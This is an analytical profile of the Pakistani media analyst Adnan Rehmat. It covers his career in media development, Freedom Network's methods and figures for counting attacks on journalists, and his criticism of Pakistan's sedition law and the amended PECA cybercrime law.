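# Adnan Rehmat: his career and his work on press freedom, online regulation and AI in Pakistan

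## His career and the media system he works in

Adnan Rehmat is a Pakistani journalist, columnist and media analyst. He began reporting in the late 1980s and has worked for at least twenty years in media development, the usually donor-funded effort to improve journalists' skills, safety, legal protection and finances. He ran the Pakistan office of Internews, an American non-profit that trains journalists, and later directed Intermedia Pakistan, an Islamabad organisation that grew out of it. He then managed programmes for International Media Support (IMS), a Danish NGO that supports journalism in countries in conflict or transition. He also writes or co-writes annual reports on press freedom and crimes against journalists for Freedom Network, an Islamabad media watchdog founded in 2013.

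According to the *Speakers’ Profile* of the Sustainable Development Policy Institute, an Islamabad think tank, Rehmat has worked for over three decades in Pakistan, South Asia and the Gulf. The profile confirms that he led projects for Internews and IMS, and adds that he advises government agencies, NGOs and media houses. It gives no dates and omits Intermedia, so the order of his posts has to come from the organisations' own documents and from press reports.

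### Newspapers, then Internews

Rehmat told the researcher and journalist Haroon ur Rasheed Baloch in *Power and people*, a 2023 interview about AI in Pakistani newsrooms, that he started in journalism in the late 1980s. He recalled that the military's public relations wing then sent newsrooms typed notes to use as news. His biography on Intermedia's *About Us* page, as of November 2007, says his "formal career" began in 1990, and the word "formal" may explain the difference. It says he worked for several newspapers and news agencies, some of which he managed or founded, but doesn't name them. From 1998 he wrote a yearly report on the state of Pakistani media. The biography also traces his interest in journalism to a letter he sent a Sri Lankan newspaper at the age of eleven, correcting its statistics about Pakistan.

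He moved into media development after a change in the law. Until 2002 the state owned all terrestrial television and radio in Pakistan. That year General Pervez Musharraf's government created the Pakistan Electronic Media Regulatory Authority (PEMRA), which licenses and regulates private broadcasters. *Pakistan Media Comes of Age Despite Rising Violence* (Rehmat, 2007) reports that five years later the country had about 130 private FM stations and 50 private television channels. Few people had experience running such stations, and even fewer knew the law that governed them.

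Internews set out to fill that gap with $1 million from the American government in April 2003 and another $848,000 for the year from August 2004. *Developing Open Media in Pakistan* (Sigal and Rehmat, 2006), the progress report to the US aid agency, lists Rehmat as country director and is the most detailed record of what an office under his management did. Radio producers took eight-week courses that began with two weeks of classes. They spent the other six weeks back at their own stations, where each made six fifteen-minute programmes on a borrowed recorder and trainers sent comments. Nine of the twelve people on the first course finished all six programmes. Internews also built a radio station at a women's university in Rawalpindi and held three "law clinics" where station staff could learn about licensing, copyright and defamation.

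The office also lobbied against a bill, passed by the National Assembly in May 2005, that would have let police arrest broadcast journalists without a warrant. Internews lawyers briefed legislators and collected signatures. On 2 June, 80 of the 100 senators backed a motion to send the bill to a committee that would hear from journalists. Rehmat signed an agreement under which a human rights group of 90 legislators would act as "Friends of the Media" in parliament. A joint committee of both houses was still discussing the bill when Sigal and Rehmat wrote in February 2006. In their report to Internews's funder, they naturally give Internews much of the credit, but broadcasters' associations and the main journalists' union also opposed the bill.

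### Intermedia and the safety meeting of 2013

Internews Pakistan created Intermedia as a legal resource centre for journalists, with US State Department funding, according to a January 2008 version of Intermedia's *About Us* page. An unverified directory entry, Peace Insight's *Intermedia*, dates its founding to 2005. Intermedia was a registered trust at the same Islamabad address as Internews. Rehmat published his 2007 media report under its name and sat on its board of trustees by November of that year. By March 2013 he was its executive director. The accounts that give him this title do not include the dates he took or left the post.

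Those accounts are all about the same conference on the safety of Pakistani journalists, which Intermedia organised in Islamabad on 6 and 7 March 2013. According to *Pakistan’s new effort to improve safety, combat impunity* (2013), a blog post from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in New York, representatives of 40 press groups, development organisations and media houses attended. UNESCO, IMS and the Open Society Foundations supported the conference. Its purpose was to launch in Pakistan a United Nations plan against impunity, the failure to punish those who attack or kill journalists.

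Much of a media development manager's work consists of finding funders, bringing rivals together and trying to set up a body that will carry on. Intermedia had prepared for the conference in November 2012 by drafting a national safety plan with the Pakistan Federal Union of Journalists. At the conference Rehmat asked the participants whether they had "decided we have failed", and he pressed media owners to do more for their staff. "Those cameras you see are insured, but the people behind them are not," he said. The two-day conference produced a Pakistani coalition on media safety and a group of more than a dozen international organisations that would back it. Naeem (2013) reported in *Combating impunity*, for the Express Tribune, that the participants nominated Rehmat to the Pakistani coalition's working committee, along with the television journalists Hamid Mir and Mazhar Abbas and the head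 of the Pakistan Press Foundation.

Accounts differ on who attended the conference, which matters because the UN plan depended on governments and employers. *Journalist safety takes centre stage in Pakistan*, IMS's own account by Reventlow, lists media houses, security agencies and the Pakistani government among those present. Naeem wrote that representatives of the government and of media houses stayed away. Rehmat told the newspaper that only four people from political parties had come despite confirmations, and that the editors' and publishers' guilds had promised to attend but did not. The newspaper's version is more convincing, because IMS was a sponsor with a reason to report good attendance and Rehmat, the organiser, was himself complaining about absences. The conference produced a coalition of journalists and NGOs, but no commitment from the people who employ journalists or from those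 who could prosecute their killers.

### IMS and the Digital Media Alliance

Rehmat moved from Intermedia to IMS, which was already funding Intermedia in 2013. The date of the move is unclear. *DigiMAP celebrates its first anniversary* (Journalism Pakistan, 2021) calls him IMS's country representative, and in the 2023 interview he described himself as a programme manager. He was still working on IMS's behalf in May 2026, as a "media development strategist and analyst", according to the Freedom Network report *Regulatory Repression of Freedom of Expression* (Rehmat and Khattak, 2026).

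The Digital Media Alliance of Pakistan (DigiMAP) is an association of small news outlets that exist only online and have no tie to legacy media (newspapers, television and radio). It was formed in November 2020 with support from Freedom Network, according to Freedom Network's *Digital Media Alliance of Pakistan (DigiMAP)*. Rehmat told Baloch that he works with the alliance, and said "we decided" when describing the rule against legacy members. Noor's *DigiMAP Announced Newly Elected Cabinet* lists the officers elected for the term to March 2025, and Rehmat is not among them.

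The associations that represent Pakistani broadcasters and newspapers consist mostly of owners. In an interview for *Challenges of viability, sustainability and resilience of indie digital journalism platforms* (Rehmat and Alam, 2023), DigiMAP's president, Sabookh Syed, argued that these associations look after business interests. He wanted a separate one for public interest journalism, reporting that gives people information they need to act on or to hold power to account. He said the large outlets neglect subjects such as health, minorities, transgender people and enforced disappearances. Rehmat similarly told Baloch that the way to judge how plural a media system is would be to look at its hardest subjects. He chose religious minorities, who are few and whom hardly anyone wants to write about. At DigiMAP's first anniversary, where Rehmat spoke, the association gave its awards to three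 reporters who had covered religious minorities.

Rehmat says the alliance grew from 14 members to 40 in three years. Other counts also show growth, but from a different starting point. Journalism Pakistan reported 11 members in December 2021, Noor reported 25 in March 2023, and Freedom Network gives 39 on an undated page. A rise from 25 to 40 within a few months of 2023 looks steep. Rehmat may have counted outlets that were not yet full members. Noor mentions two such outlets.

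Membership is a poor measure of health because the outlets have very little money. Syed said that advertisers prefer to pay YouTube and other platforms, which act as middlemen, and conceded that his colleagues "are not business savvy". Haroon Rashid, managing editor of Independent Urdu, thought that Pakistani digital outlets rely too heavily on what social media platforms pay them. Rehmat and Alam printed these complaints at length and said that the study was not a scientific mapping. But IMS supports the sector and assisted with the study, and an IMS employee co-wrote it. An outside evaluation would be better evidence of whether the alliance has made its members more viable.

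### His published writing

Rehmat's bylined journalism is scattered. Dawn, Pakistan's leading English-language daily, lists three pieces on its *Stories by Adnan Rehmat* page: a July 2014 analysis of the role of narratives in war, and book reviews from December 2020 and February 2022. SAMSN's *Adnan Rehmat* page records a June 2015 blog post, hosted by the International Federation of Journalists, on the launch of a television channel. He also directed The News on Sunday's seven-part special report on the killing of journalists. CPJ's *Intermedia Pakistan* page praises the report warmly. He has written more steadily for Arab News Pakistan, and Arab News' *Adnan Rehmat* page includes columns on the sedition law and political dynasties.

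Rehmat's columns tend to open with a comparison or a concession. His August 2022 column on dynasties begins with the ruling families of India, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh before turning to Pakistan's Bhuttos and Sharifs, treating the problem in Pakistan as part of a regional pattern. In an Arab News column in February 2022, he welcomed a government order for master plans for 80 cities but doubted, given the country's record of governance, that anyone would carry it out.

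Rehmat's 2007 media report opens with a count of attacks on journalists. He then considers why a political crisis that spring had gone so differently from earlier ones. In the coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999, Rehmat wrote, the army took over the state broadcasters, and most people did not learn what had happened until the next day. When Musharraf tried to dismiss the chief justice in March 2007, private channels reported it within minutes. A week later police attacked the Islamabad office of the channel Geo, again on live television, and Musharraf apologised to the nation. Newspapers sold 5 million copies, with five readers each, in a country of 160 million, so Rehmat estimated that about 135 million people depended on television and radio. He gave the state little credit for licensing private channels, which he thought it did because Pakistanis had been turning to Indian television for news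 of their own army's setbacks in the Kargil conflict of 1999.

From this he concluded that the media had become the voice of the people and that the state could no longer dictate the news. The comparison with 1999 is a good one, but on its own it is too little evidence for so broad a conclusion. He has continued to treat 2002 as the dividing line. When the government proposed a single regulator for all media, he warned that it would return the country to the time before private broadcasting (Journalism Pakistan, *PMDA to take Pakistan back to pre-2002 days*, 2021).

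### Owners, advertisers and the state

By 2023 Rehmat was describing a much more cautious industry. He told Baloch that the state was still one of the country's three largest media owners, more than twenty years after private broadcasting began. Government advertising is also a main source of income for private media companies, and Rehmat and Khattak describe officials withholding it from some media houses as a potent form of censorship, in an industry that often pays its staff late. PEMRA can also suspend a channel. The main law used to control online speech is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 (PECA), a cybercrime law amended in 2025. The authorities increasingly use it for surveillance, according to the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) in its *Pakistan Press Freedom Report 2025-26* (2026).

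Private advertisers have similar influence. Rehmat said the large outlets publish very little news about telecom companies, food and drink brands, banks and property developers.

Rehmat divides the private owners into two groups. "Media Only" owners have no other business, while "Media Also" owners made their money elsewhere, kept those interests, and entered the media in recent years. He expects the Media Only companies to behave more professionally because they have large audiences that they need to keep, and he puts the Dawn and Jang groups ahead of the rest. He leaves the other half of the reasoning mostly unsaid, which is that an owner with a second business has more than an audience to protect, and may keep a news channel that persuades nobody as long as it is useful in dealing with officials.

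The distinction is useful, but Rehmat's comments about Geo in the same interview are the best evidence of its limits. He called Geo, which belongs to the Jang group, the most influential private channel in the country, and said the first half hour of its nine o'clock bulletin is one headline after another. He explained that the government tolerates headlines as long as the details stay out, and that public-sector advertising goes mainly to television. Media houses that understand this, he said, "have simply given up investigative journalism". A Media Only owner may have no cement plant or housing scheme for the state to threaten, but it still needs a licence and still sells advertising to the government. Amber Rahim Shamsi, who directs a journalism training centre in Karachi, gave Rehmat and Alam a different test, which also applies to online start-ups: how well an outlet separates its newsroom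 from its business interests, whatever they are.

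## How his reports count attacks on journalists

Freedom Network publishes two reports a year that count attacks on Pakistani journalists. One comes out for World Press Freedom Day on 3 May and covers freedom of expression in general, with a chapter on safety. The other, the Impunity Report, comes out just before 2 November, the UN's day against impunity for crimes against journalists. Rehmat wrote the May 2024 report alone. He has since shared the byline with Iqbal Khattak, Freedom Network's executive director, although sources differ on the May 2025 report. Freedom Network (2025) credited both men, while Dawn (2025) credited only Rehmat.

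Freedom Network counts physical assaults, legal cases, harassment and censorship as "violations", according to Arab News' *‘Violations’ against Pakistani journalists surged 60% in past year* (2025). A single total can therefore include both murders and abusive messages.

### From an incident to an entry

The figures come from "safety hubs" that Freedom Network has run with press clubs since 2016. In the May 2026 report, Rehmat and Khattak list eight clubs, in Islamabad, Karachi, Lahore, Multan, Quetta, Peshawar, Gilgit and Muzaffarabad. Three virtual hubs cover women, digital journalists and members of religious minorities. When a hub learns of an incident, it records the details on a standard template and checks them with press clubs, unions, the employer, the journalist or the family. Staff then assign the incident to a category, such as legal threat, arrest, detention or assault (Freedom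 Network, *18 Threat Cases Targeting Journalists Documented During First Quarter of 2026*, 2026). They also note the place, the medium and the suspected perpetrator, or "threat actor". The hubs also mediate for victims, and in serious cases Freedom Network helps victims from a safety fund it manages.

Freedom Network counts incidents rather than people or court cases in its monthly reports. *Legal & Digital Threats Continue To Chase Journalists Across Pakistan* (2026) has 11 entries for July 2026. One concerns Syed Zeeshan Gillani, a television editor whose channel had broadcast a programme about a shopping mall in Multan. The mall's owner complained that the programme was false. In March the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), which investigates offences under PECA, registered four cases against Gillani and the channel. Gillani went to jail on 15 July after the High Court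 refused him bail, and was granted bail six days later. Freedom Network recorded all of this as one "actual legal action". A criminal case in Layyah that named two journalists is also one entry.

The state's share of the attacks includes some disputes that private people began. In July a lawyer asked the NCCIA to open a case against Muhammad Awais, a television reporter in Lahore, over a video. The agency had not yet decided what to do, but Freedom Network listed the complaint as a threat of legal action by a state actor. When a businessman's lawyers sent a legal notice to Lal Wazir, a freelance reporter, Freedom Network listed it under non-state actors. The label seems to depend on where a complaint goes rather than who makes it. There is a case for this, since only the state can arrest anyone.

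Standards of evidence also vary. The July report lists the end of Munizae Jahangir's programme on Aaj TV under "censorship". Journalists' groups suspected political pressure, but neither she nor the channel confirmed it. The monthly entry explains this doubt, but an annual total does not show it.

### The 129 cases in the May 2026 report

Rehmat and Khattak counted 129 violations between May 2025 and March 2026. The largest group was legal, with 37 threats of legal action and 21 legal actions. There were also 16 assaults that caused injury and 11 threats of harm short of murder. These four categories account for 85 cases, or 65.9% of the total. The rest include eight arrests, seven detentions, five attempted murders and two murders.

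State authorities were the suspected perpetrators in 82 cases, or 63.6%. They accounted for all 21 legal actions and 28 of the 37 threats of legal action. Non-state actors accounted for 24 cases, with a larger share of physical attacks. In another 14, the perpetrator was unknown. Political parties, criminal gangs and others accounted for the remaining nine.

Rehmat and Khattak state in a disclaimer that they and Freedom Network rely on victims or their families to name the perpetrators and cannot verify this independently. This is a serious weakness when masked men shoot a reporter, but it matters less when a government agency issues a summons. Legal actions, legal threats and arrests make up 56 of the 82 cases attributed to the state, and most of these should leave a document.

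The regional split has changed a great deal in two years. In *Pakistan Freedom of Expression and Media Report 2024*, Rehmat (2024) counted 104 violations over the same eleven months of 2023-24.

| Region | May 2023 to March 2024 | May 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 13 | 52 |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 24 | 30 |
| Islamabad | 27 | 21 |
| Balochistan | 4 | 11 |
| Sindh | 34 | 9 |
| Azad Jammu and Kashmir | 2 | 5 |
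| Gilgit-Baltistan | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **104** | **129** |

Sindh went from the most dangerous region to one with relatively few cases, while cases in Punjab quadrupled. Part of this shift is probably real, since most of the PECA cases against journalists that Freedom Network documented in 2025 were in Punjab. Part may also be due to differences in how well each hub works. Rehmat and Khattak caution that a small regional total can mean either fewer incidents or poorer documentation.

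The network may also have changed. Freedom Network's *Journalists Face Mounting Legal and Physical Threats in December 2025* lists eight press clubs, but the release on the first quarter of 2026 lists only six, without Karachi and Islamabad. Freedom Network still recorded cases in Sindh and Islamabad in 2026, so if it lost those two hubs, it had other ways to learn of incidents there.

The count of two murders is probably one too low. Rehmat and Khattak name three journalists killed in 2025. Gunmen shot A. D. Shar in Sindh on 15 April, masked men murdered Abdul Latif Baloch at his home in Balochistan on 24 May, and attackers shot Imtiaz Mir in his vehicle in Karachi on 21 September. Shar died before the counting period began, so only the other two fall within it. But Freedom Network's release on the first quarter of 2026 lists a third murder within the period, that of Shahzad Gujjar, a district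 reporter in Layyah, Punjab. Members of a timber mafia allegedly shot him because of his reporting and killed his brother in the same attack. The May report does not name him, and its summary mentions murders only in Sindh and Balochistan.

### Whether attacks are rising

The best-known figure from these reports is a rise of "nearly 60%" in violations, from the Impunity Report 2025, which Rehmat and Khattak also wrote. Freedom Network's press release for that report, *From Bad To Worse* (2025), gives a total of 142 violations from November 2024 to September 2025. It compares this with "the previous year" but gives no number for that year.

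The obvious baseline is the total in the Impunity Report 2024. Freedom Network's *Deadly Year For Journalists As Impunity Compromises Safety* (2024) gives that total as 57, for the ten months from November 2023 to August 2024. A rise from 57 to 142 is 149%, not 60%. The increase of 85 cases is 60% of 142, so someone most likely divided by the new total instead of the old one. A true rise of 60% would need a baseline of about 89. If 57 is the right baseline, Freedom Network badly understated its own headline figure. Dawn's *Punjab, Islamabad ‘most dangerous for journalists’* (2025) and Arab News both repeated the 60%.

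The newest total is in the Impunity Report 2026, again by Rehmat and Khattak. IANS's *Pakistan remains 'deeply hostile' to journalism, media professionals* (2026) gives it as 97 violations from October 2025 to August 2026. The five totals look like this:

| Report | Period | Months | Violations | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | May 2023 to March 2024 | 11 | 104 | 9.5 |
| Impunity 2024 | November 2023 to August 2024 | 10 | 57 | 5.7 |
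| Impunity 2025 | November 2024 to September 2025 | 11 | 142 | 12.9 |
| May 2026 | May 2025 to March 2026 | 11 | 129 | 11.7 |
| Impunity 2026 | October 2025 to August 2026 | 11 | 97 | 8.8 |

The size of the rise depends heavily on the baseline. The count of 57 cases in 2023-24 was unusually low, so any comparison with it shows a large rise. The two May reports, which cover the same months of the year, show a 24% increase over two years.

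The totals of 142 and 129 both include cases from May to September 2025, so the difference between them is also not a 9% fall in a year. If the two reports used the same records for those five months, October 2025 to March 2026 had 13 fewer cases than November 2024 to April 2025. That is a modest decline between two half-years, and the totals alone don't show how many cases either half-year had.

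The counts for shorter periods help here because Rehmat and Khattak write that the monthly reports use the same data. The first quarter of 2026 had 18 cases, 14 of them by state actors. Subtracting these from 129 leaves 111 for the last eight months of 2025, or about 14 a month, compared with six a month in the first quarter of 2026. Freedom Network then reported a 22% increase for the second quarter, which implies about 22 cases. Journalism Pakistan's *Four journalist legal cases, one death threat recorded in May* (2026) gives five cases for May, and its *Nine journalist threat cases recorded across Pakistan in June* gives nine for June. July had 11. By October the count was back to five, with state actors involved in four (Journalism Pakistan's *State actors cited in four of five media threat cases* (2026)). Monthly counts this small vary a lot, so a single month is a poor guide.

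The last two Impunity Reports give the cleanest comparison because they cover eleven months each and do not overlap. Violations fell by about a third, from 142 to 97. Rehmat and Khattak argue that "fewer violations did not mean greater safety", pointing to the severity of the cases and their spread across the country. They titled the latest report *From Violence to Lawfare*, meaning that legal procedure has become the punishment. The figures show little sign of such a shift, at least over the past year. Legal actions and threats of them made up 45% of cases in the May report (58 of 129) and 46% in the latest (45 of 97). The latest period also included one work-related killing, three attempted murders and 11 assaults.

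A separate watchdog's count supports Freedom Network's high figure for 2025. The Pakistan Press Foundation documented 137 incidents from January to October that year, according to Dawn's *Watchdog paints 2025 as ‘bleak year’ for Pakistani media* (2025). That is about 14 a month, close to Freedom Network's 13 for a similar period. The two organisations must have recorded many of the same events, and their definitions differ, but the similar counts make it unlikely that Freedom Network invented or greatly inflated its figure.

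### What the hubs miss

Rehmat and Khattak say their list is not exhaustive and the true number may be higher. The best evidence for this is a set of regional reports that Freedom Network published in 2025. Rehmat co-wrote the reports on South Punjab and on Azad Jammu and Kashmir with Khattak, and those on Central and North Punjab with Minahil Shahab, who leads Freedom Network's programmes. Another author covered Balochistan. The May 2026 report draws on all of these reports.

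Much of the pressure they describe would never reach a hub as an incident, because no case arises when a reporter obeys. In North Punjab, officials telephone or visit reporters to discourage them from publishing. Militants in the former tribal districts of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa ban "anti-jihad" content, and security institutions there forbid coverage of militant attacks and civilian casualties. Gilgit-Baltistan accounted for one of the 129 violations, but its journalists also face intimidation from extremist groups and land mafias.

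Low pay adds to the pressure on reporters. Some in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa earn as little as 12,000 rupees a month, well below the provincial minimum wage, and many in Punjab who work with major channels receive no salary. The journalists' union has split into at least four factions, which leaves reporters with less help when they are threatened.

This gives some support to the claim that a lower count need not mean journalists are safer, but it also makes the claim hard to test. If a rise in violations shows repression and a fall shows self-censorship, neither could be evidence that safety has improved. Regular surveys asking journalists what they had left out would help to show whether a fall came from self-censorship or greater safety.

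### Killings and convictions

Impunity is easier to measure, because killings are hard to hide and convictions are public. Rehmat and Khattak write that over 190 journalists died in attacks between 2000 and 2025 and that only two of those cases led to convictions. *In pursuit of justice* (Bukhari, 2025) cites a lower figure from Freedom Network's 2024 report, over 150 killings in 25 years. Bukhari found that justice was done in only one case, that of Wali Khan Babar.

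Murders committed between the two reports can't explain a gap of about 40 in their totals, since the annual counts are in single figures. The totals probably come from different lists, one of which may include other media workers or deaths with no clear link to journalism. The May 2026 report gives the higher figure without a source. By any of these counts, nearly every killer has gone unpunished.

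In 2021 Pakistan's federal parliament and the province of Sindh each passed an act to protect journalists that provides for a safety commission. The Impunity Report 2024 introduced a "Media Impunity Index" that scored governments out of ten for their progress. Sindh scored nine, the federal government eight and Punjab one. Yet in the same report Sindh had the most violations, 21 of the 57, including three murders, and Freedom Network acknowledged that neither Sindh nor the federal government had set up a working commission. The index therefore measures legislation, and a high score is little evidence that anyone catches the murderers of journalists.

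Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif responded on 2 November 2025, promising to "take all necessary measures to enable effective investigation of crimes against journalists", according to Arab News' *Pakistani journalists faced at least 125 incidents of ‘violations’ in past year* (2026). The government set up the federal commission that month. The Pakistan Press Foundation found that a year later the commission still had no published rules or complaint procedures, although in October 2026 it had moved to accept complaints manually (Journalism Pakistan's *PPF flags gaps in Pakistan's journalist safety system*). Older cases have not progressed either. CPJ's *Despite Pakistan’s promises, unsolved journalist murders remain persistent* describes a joint investigation with Reporters Without Borders into the murder of Shan Dahar, whose family has waited more than twelve years for justice.

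### Errors in the reports

The May 2026 report contains mistakes that a careful edit would have caught, the most important of which concerns PECA. Rehmat and Khattak write that 30 journalists faced 36 proceedings under the law up to October 2025. But only 22 of those cases were under PECA. The other 14 were under the Pakistan Penal Code, as Dawn had reported six months earlier. The confusion seems to have begun at Freedom Network, whose 2025 press release puts all 36 under PECA and then gives the correct split in the next paragraph. The error matters because it overstates how often PECA was used, and the report's central argument is that the law has become the main weapon against journalists.

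The report also has less serious errors, which don't affect the 129 cases. One chapter dates the sentencing of the lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha to January 2026, and the next dates it to July 2025. January is correct, since the footnote to the July date cites a newspaper story from 24 January 2026. One chapter dates Punjab's defamation law to 2025 and another to 2024. These inconsistencies suggest that nobody checked the chapters against one another. For dates and legal details, the sources in the footnotes are safer to cite than the report itself.

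### Rehmat, IMS and independence

IMS supports both series of reports and has employed Rehmat. The May 2024 acknowledgements thanked IMS for its support, gave Freedom Network sole responsibility for the contents, and called Rehmat "an independent media analyst and media development strategist". He had described himself as an IMS programme manager the year before. His position may have changed in between, but the acknowledgements did not mention that he had worked for the sponsor. The 2026 report is more open and says he co-wrote it "on behalf of" IMS.

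Freedom Network manages the hubs, helps the victims, campaigns for new laws and publishes the results, all with support from donors who fund work on journalists' safety. It therefore has some reason to find that the problem is serious, but there is no sign that this has distorted the counts. Freedom Network names the journalists in its monthly entries, so outsiders can check them, and it published the fall to 97 even while arguing that the fall was not reassuring.

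The conflict of interest is plainer where the reports discuss IMS's own projects. Rehmat has ties to IMS, which supported his 2024 report. The report describes "success stories" among small digital outlets, including members of DigiMAP, the alliance he works with. Six of the outlets published at least 60 stories on marginalised communities in 2023. IMS and a partner organisation had trained the contributors, about 88% of whom said their journalism had improved.

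## His case against Pakistan's controls on online speech

Freedom Network counts how often the state goes after journalists, and Rehmat gives his explanation for it in his columns. The fullest version is in *The crackdown on cyberspace only cripples Pakistan’s digital future*, an Arab News column from spring 2024, when the government had blocked X, formerly Twitter, for more than ten weeks.

### The column on X

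Rehmat wrote that the state brought television and newspapers under control years ago and that the critics they dropped went online, which left social media as the only outlet for the political opposition. Former prime minister Imran Khan used it to attack state institutions, and every government since he lost power has tried to restrict it. Khan's party won the most votes in the February 2024 election but did not take power, and critics alleged rigging. The government blocked X and told the Islamabad High Court that the platform threatened public order and the country's integrity. Rehmat thought the real reason was that officials found the criticism hard to answer.

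He expected new laws to go further. In 2023 the government had approved an E-Safety Bill and a Personal Data Protection Bill. He said they would create an authority that could fine people who post content and companies that host it. The companies would also have to open offices in Pakistan and give the state access to users' data. Rehmat warned that the bills could "cripple Pakistan’s digital economy" as well as restrict speech.

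Other journalists describe this move online. Arifa Noor said in January 2025 that the state and private players had pushed commentary onto social media by taming the mainstream media, and now wanted to go after social media too. Azeem quotes her in a February 2026 report for the National Commission for Human Rights (NCHR), a statutory body. Some of the column's other evidence is weaker. Rehmat quoted Freedom Network's May 2024 report without mentioning that he had written it. He also cited the Asia Internet Coalition, which represents Google, Facebook and other companies that would have had to pay the fines.

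### The column on sedition

Rehmat had made a similar argument about an older law in *Pakistan must delete the sedition law from its statute books*, which Arab News published on 7 February 2023. Section 124A of the Penal Code, a British colonial law, allowed life imprisonment for words that brought the government into "hatred or contempt". Police had recently arrested the politicians Sheikh Rasheed Ahmed and Fawad Chaudhry under this and other sections, and the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, an NGO, also called for repeal. Rehmat pointed out that the ruling parties' own leaders had faced the same charge when Khan was in power. He argued that critics usually object to what some generals or judges do rather than to the army or the courts themselves, and that the law should allow such criticism.

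The Lahore High Court struck down the section seven weeks later. The judge found that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and to information (Tahir, 2023, *Lahore High Court Strikes Down Pakistan’s Colonial-era Sedition Law*). But the ruling came from a provincial court, and five months later authorities in Islamabad and the other provinces were still using the law, according to Dawn's *Pakistan’s sedition law has far outlived the colonisers*.

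Rehmat accepted that speech needs some limits and proposed using defamation law against hate speech. This is the weakest part of the column, because defamation law protects a person's reputation, while hate speech usually attacks a group. Defamation law can also be used to censor, as Rehmat and Khattak later found in Punjab, where a new act set up special tribunals and allowed fines of up to 3 million rupees. They wrote that the act discouraged people from starting investigations.

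### How the amended PECA works

Both houses of parliament passed the PECA amendment in January 2025 and the president signed it, all within a week. Azeem reports that digital rights groups tried to discuss the bill with the government but never received a draft.

The new section 26A makes it an offence to intentionally spread false information that could cause "fear, panic, disorder or unrest". The offence carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million rupees (about €6,900), or both. In one chapter, Rehmat and Khattak wrongly give the maximum sentence as ten years. Human Rights Watch objected that the amendment does not define "fake or false". Whether a post counts as an offence therefore depends largely on how officials think the public might react to it.

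The amendment also created the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority (SMPRA), which takes over the telecommunications regulator's power to block content. SMPRA can order platforms to remove false material, anything "against the ideology of Pakistan", and "aspersions" on any person, including members of the armed forces, the judiciary and parliament. Rehmat's distinction between the army and some of its generals does not protect critics, because the clause on aspersions covers individuals. The Islamabad High Court struck down a similar extension of PECA's defamation clause in 2022, and Azeem sees the new wording as a way to bring that extension back.

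SMPRA's chair can block content alone but must get approval within 48 hours. The government appoints the authority's leaders and can give it binding instructions. SMPRA can also require platforms to register. The definition of a platform now includes messaging apps and, by Azeem's reading, virtual private networks (VPNs), which Pakistanis use to reach blocked sites.

Appeals against removal go to a Social Media Protection Tribunal, whose members the government appoints, and then only to the Supreme Court. The NCCIA replaced the cybercrime wing of the Federal Investigation Agency. Azeem documented officers of the old wing taking people's phones without a warrant and looking through private photographs, and she found nothing in the amendment to stop the new agency doing the same. People who have suffered no harm themselves can now file complaints. The state can too, according to *Firewall confusion*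 (2026), an opinion piece in Dawn by the director of the digital rights group Bolo Bhi.

SMPRA had no chair until March 2026, so for more than a year enforcement was mostly up to investigators and the ordinary courts. They started quickly. In February 2025 a police officer accused a digital news outlet of spreading false information and defaming the police, according to International Media Support's *In Pakistan, cyber law amendment criminalises disinformation, tightens control on digital expression*. The outlet said it had been reporting on problems with a murder investigation.

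### The charge of selective enforcement

Rehmat and Khattak argue that vague definitions let officials choose whom to prosecute. They report that the interior minister told the National Assembly in April 2026 that there had been 187 cases of deliberate false information under the amended law. The number alone does not show who the accused were, whether their posts were false or how many cases ended in conviction. Rehmat and Khattak rely on unnamed "analysts" for the claim that the cases single out dissenters.

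Their report also includes official figures from September 2025, which are more useful. They list 456 "anti-state" cases, 52 of them about the military, and 789 inquiries into content that officials considered defamatory of government bodies. These categories classify speech by whom it offends, regardless of whether it is true.

The best-known convictions are those of Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, a married couple who are both human rights lawyers. In January 2026 an Islamabad court sentenced each of them to 17 years over social media posts about state institutions. The state was the complainant, and *Firewall confusion* describes proceedings so rushed that the Supreme Court took note. The false-information offence carries only three years, so most of the sentence must come from other charges. Since 2016 PECA has included offences with much harsher penalties, such as cyberterrorism,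 which carries up to 14 years. Repealing the 2025 amendment alone would therefore probably not protect people like them from long sentences.

The Islamabad High Court was still hearing their petitions to suspend the sentences in September 2026, according to Express News' *ایمان مزاری اور ہادی علی چٹھہ کی سزا معطلی درخواستوں پر سماعت* (2026). Rediff's *Prominent Pakistani Human Rights Lawyer Couple Appeals 10-Year Jail Term* (2026) reports that the couple also received ten years for obstructing officials during a cricket match in 2024, and that they appealed in November. That case is separate and is not evidence about PECA.

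In July 2025 an Islamabad court ordered YouTube to block 27 channels that the NCCIA called "provocative". Rehmat and Khattak describe the content as largely political criticism. A higher court suspended the order within days. The case supports their charge but also shows that judges could still restrain the agency. Azeem worries that the new tribunals will make it harder to get such orders suspended.

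Private individuals also use PECA. In August 2025, four women journalists who ran a WhatsApp group faced a case under it that grew out of a dispute between a divorced couple. The complaint cited a section meant for offences such as sharing intimate images, perhaps because it lets investigators open a case without a court's approval. Clearer definitions would help in such cases too.

### The government's defence

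The information minister told the NCHR that the amendment was mainly meant to fight misinformation and fake news, particularly to protect women and minorities. He said that the Defamation Ordinance of 2002 was too weak for serious offences on social media, that the tribunals would speed up trials, and that anyone who wanted to appeal could still go to a High Court under Article 199 of the constitution. The government also says the law protects licensed journalists from unregulated voices online. On this account, the law targets people who spread falsehoods, not dissenters. In December 2025 the interior minister, Mohsin Naqvi, said that 90% of social media reporting was deceptive. If he is right, the 187 cases are a tiny fraction of those possible, which makes it more important to know how investigators choose them.

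Terrorist incidents in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa rose by 195% between March 2024 and September 2026, according to security reports cited in The Express Tribune's *PEMRA bars live coverage of blasts, firing and terrorist attacks* (2026). In July 2025 officials asked platforms to block 481 accounts that they linked to terrorist groups. Rehmat and Khattak accept that some of this enforcement deals with real threats, but they object that officials use the same justification against people who merely criticise the state.

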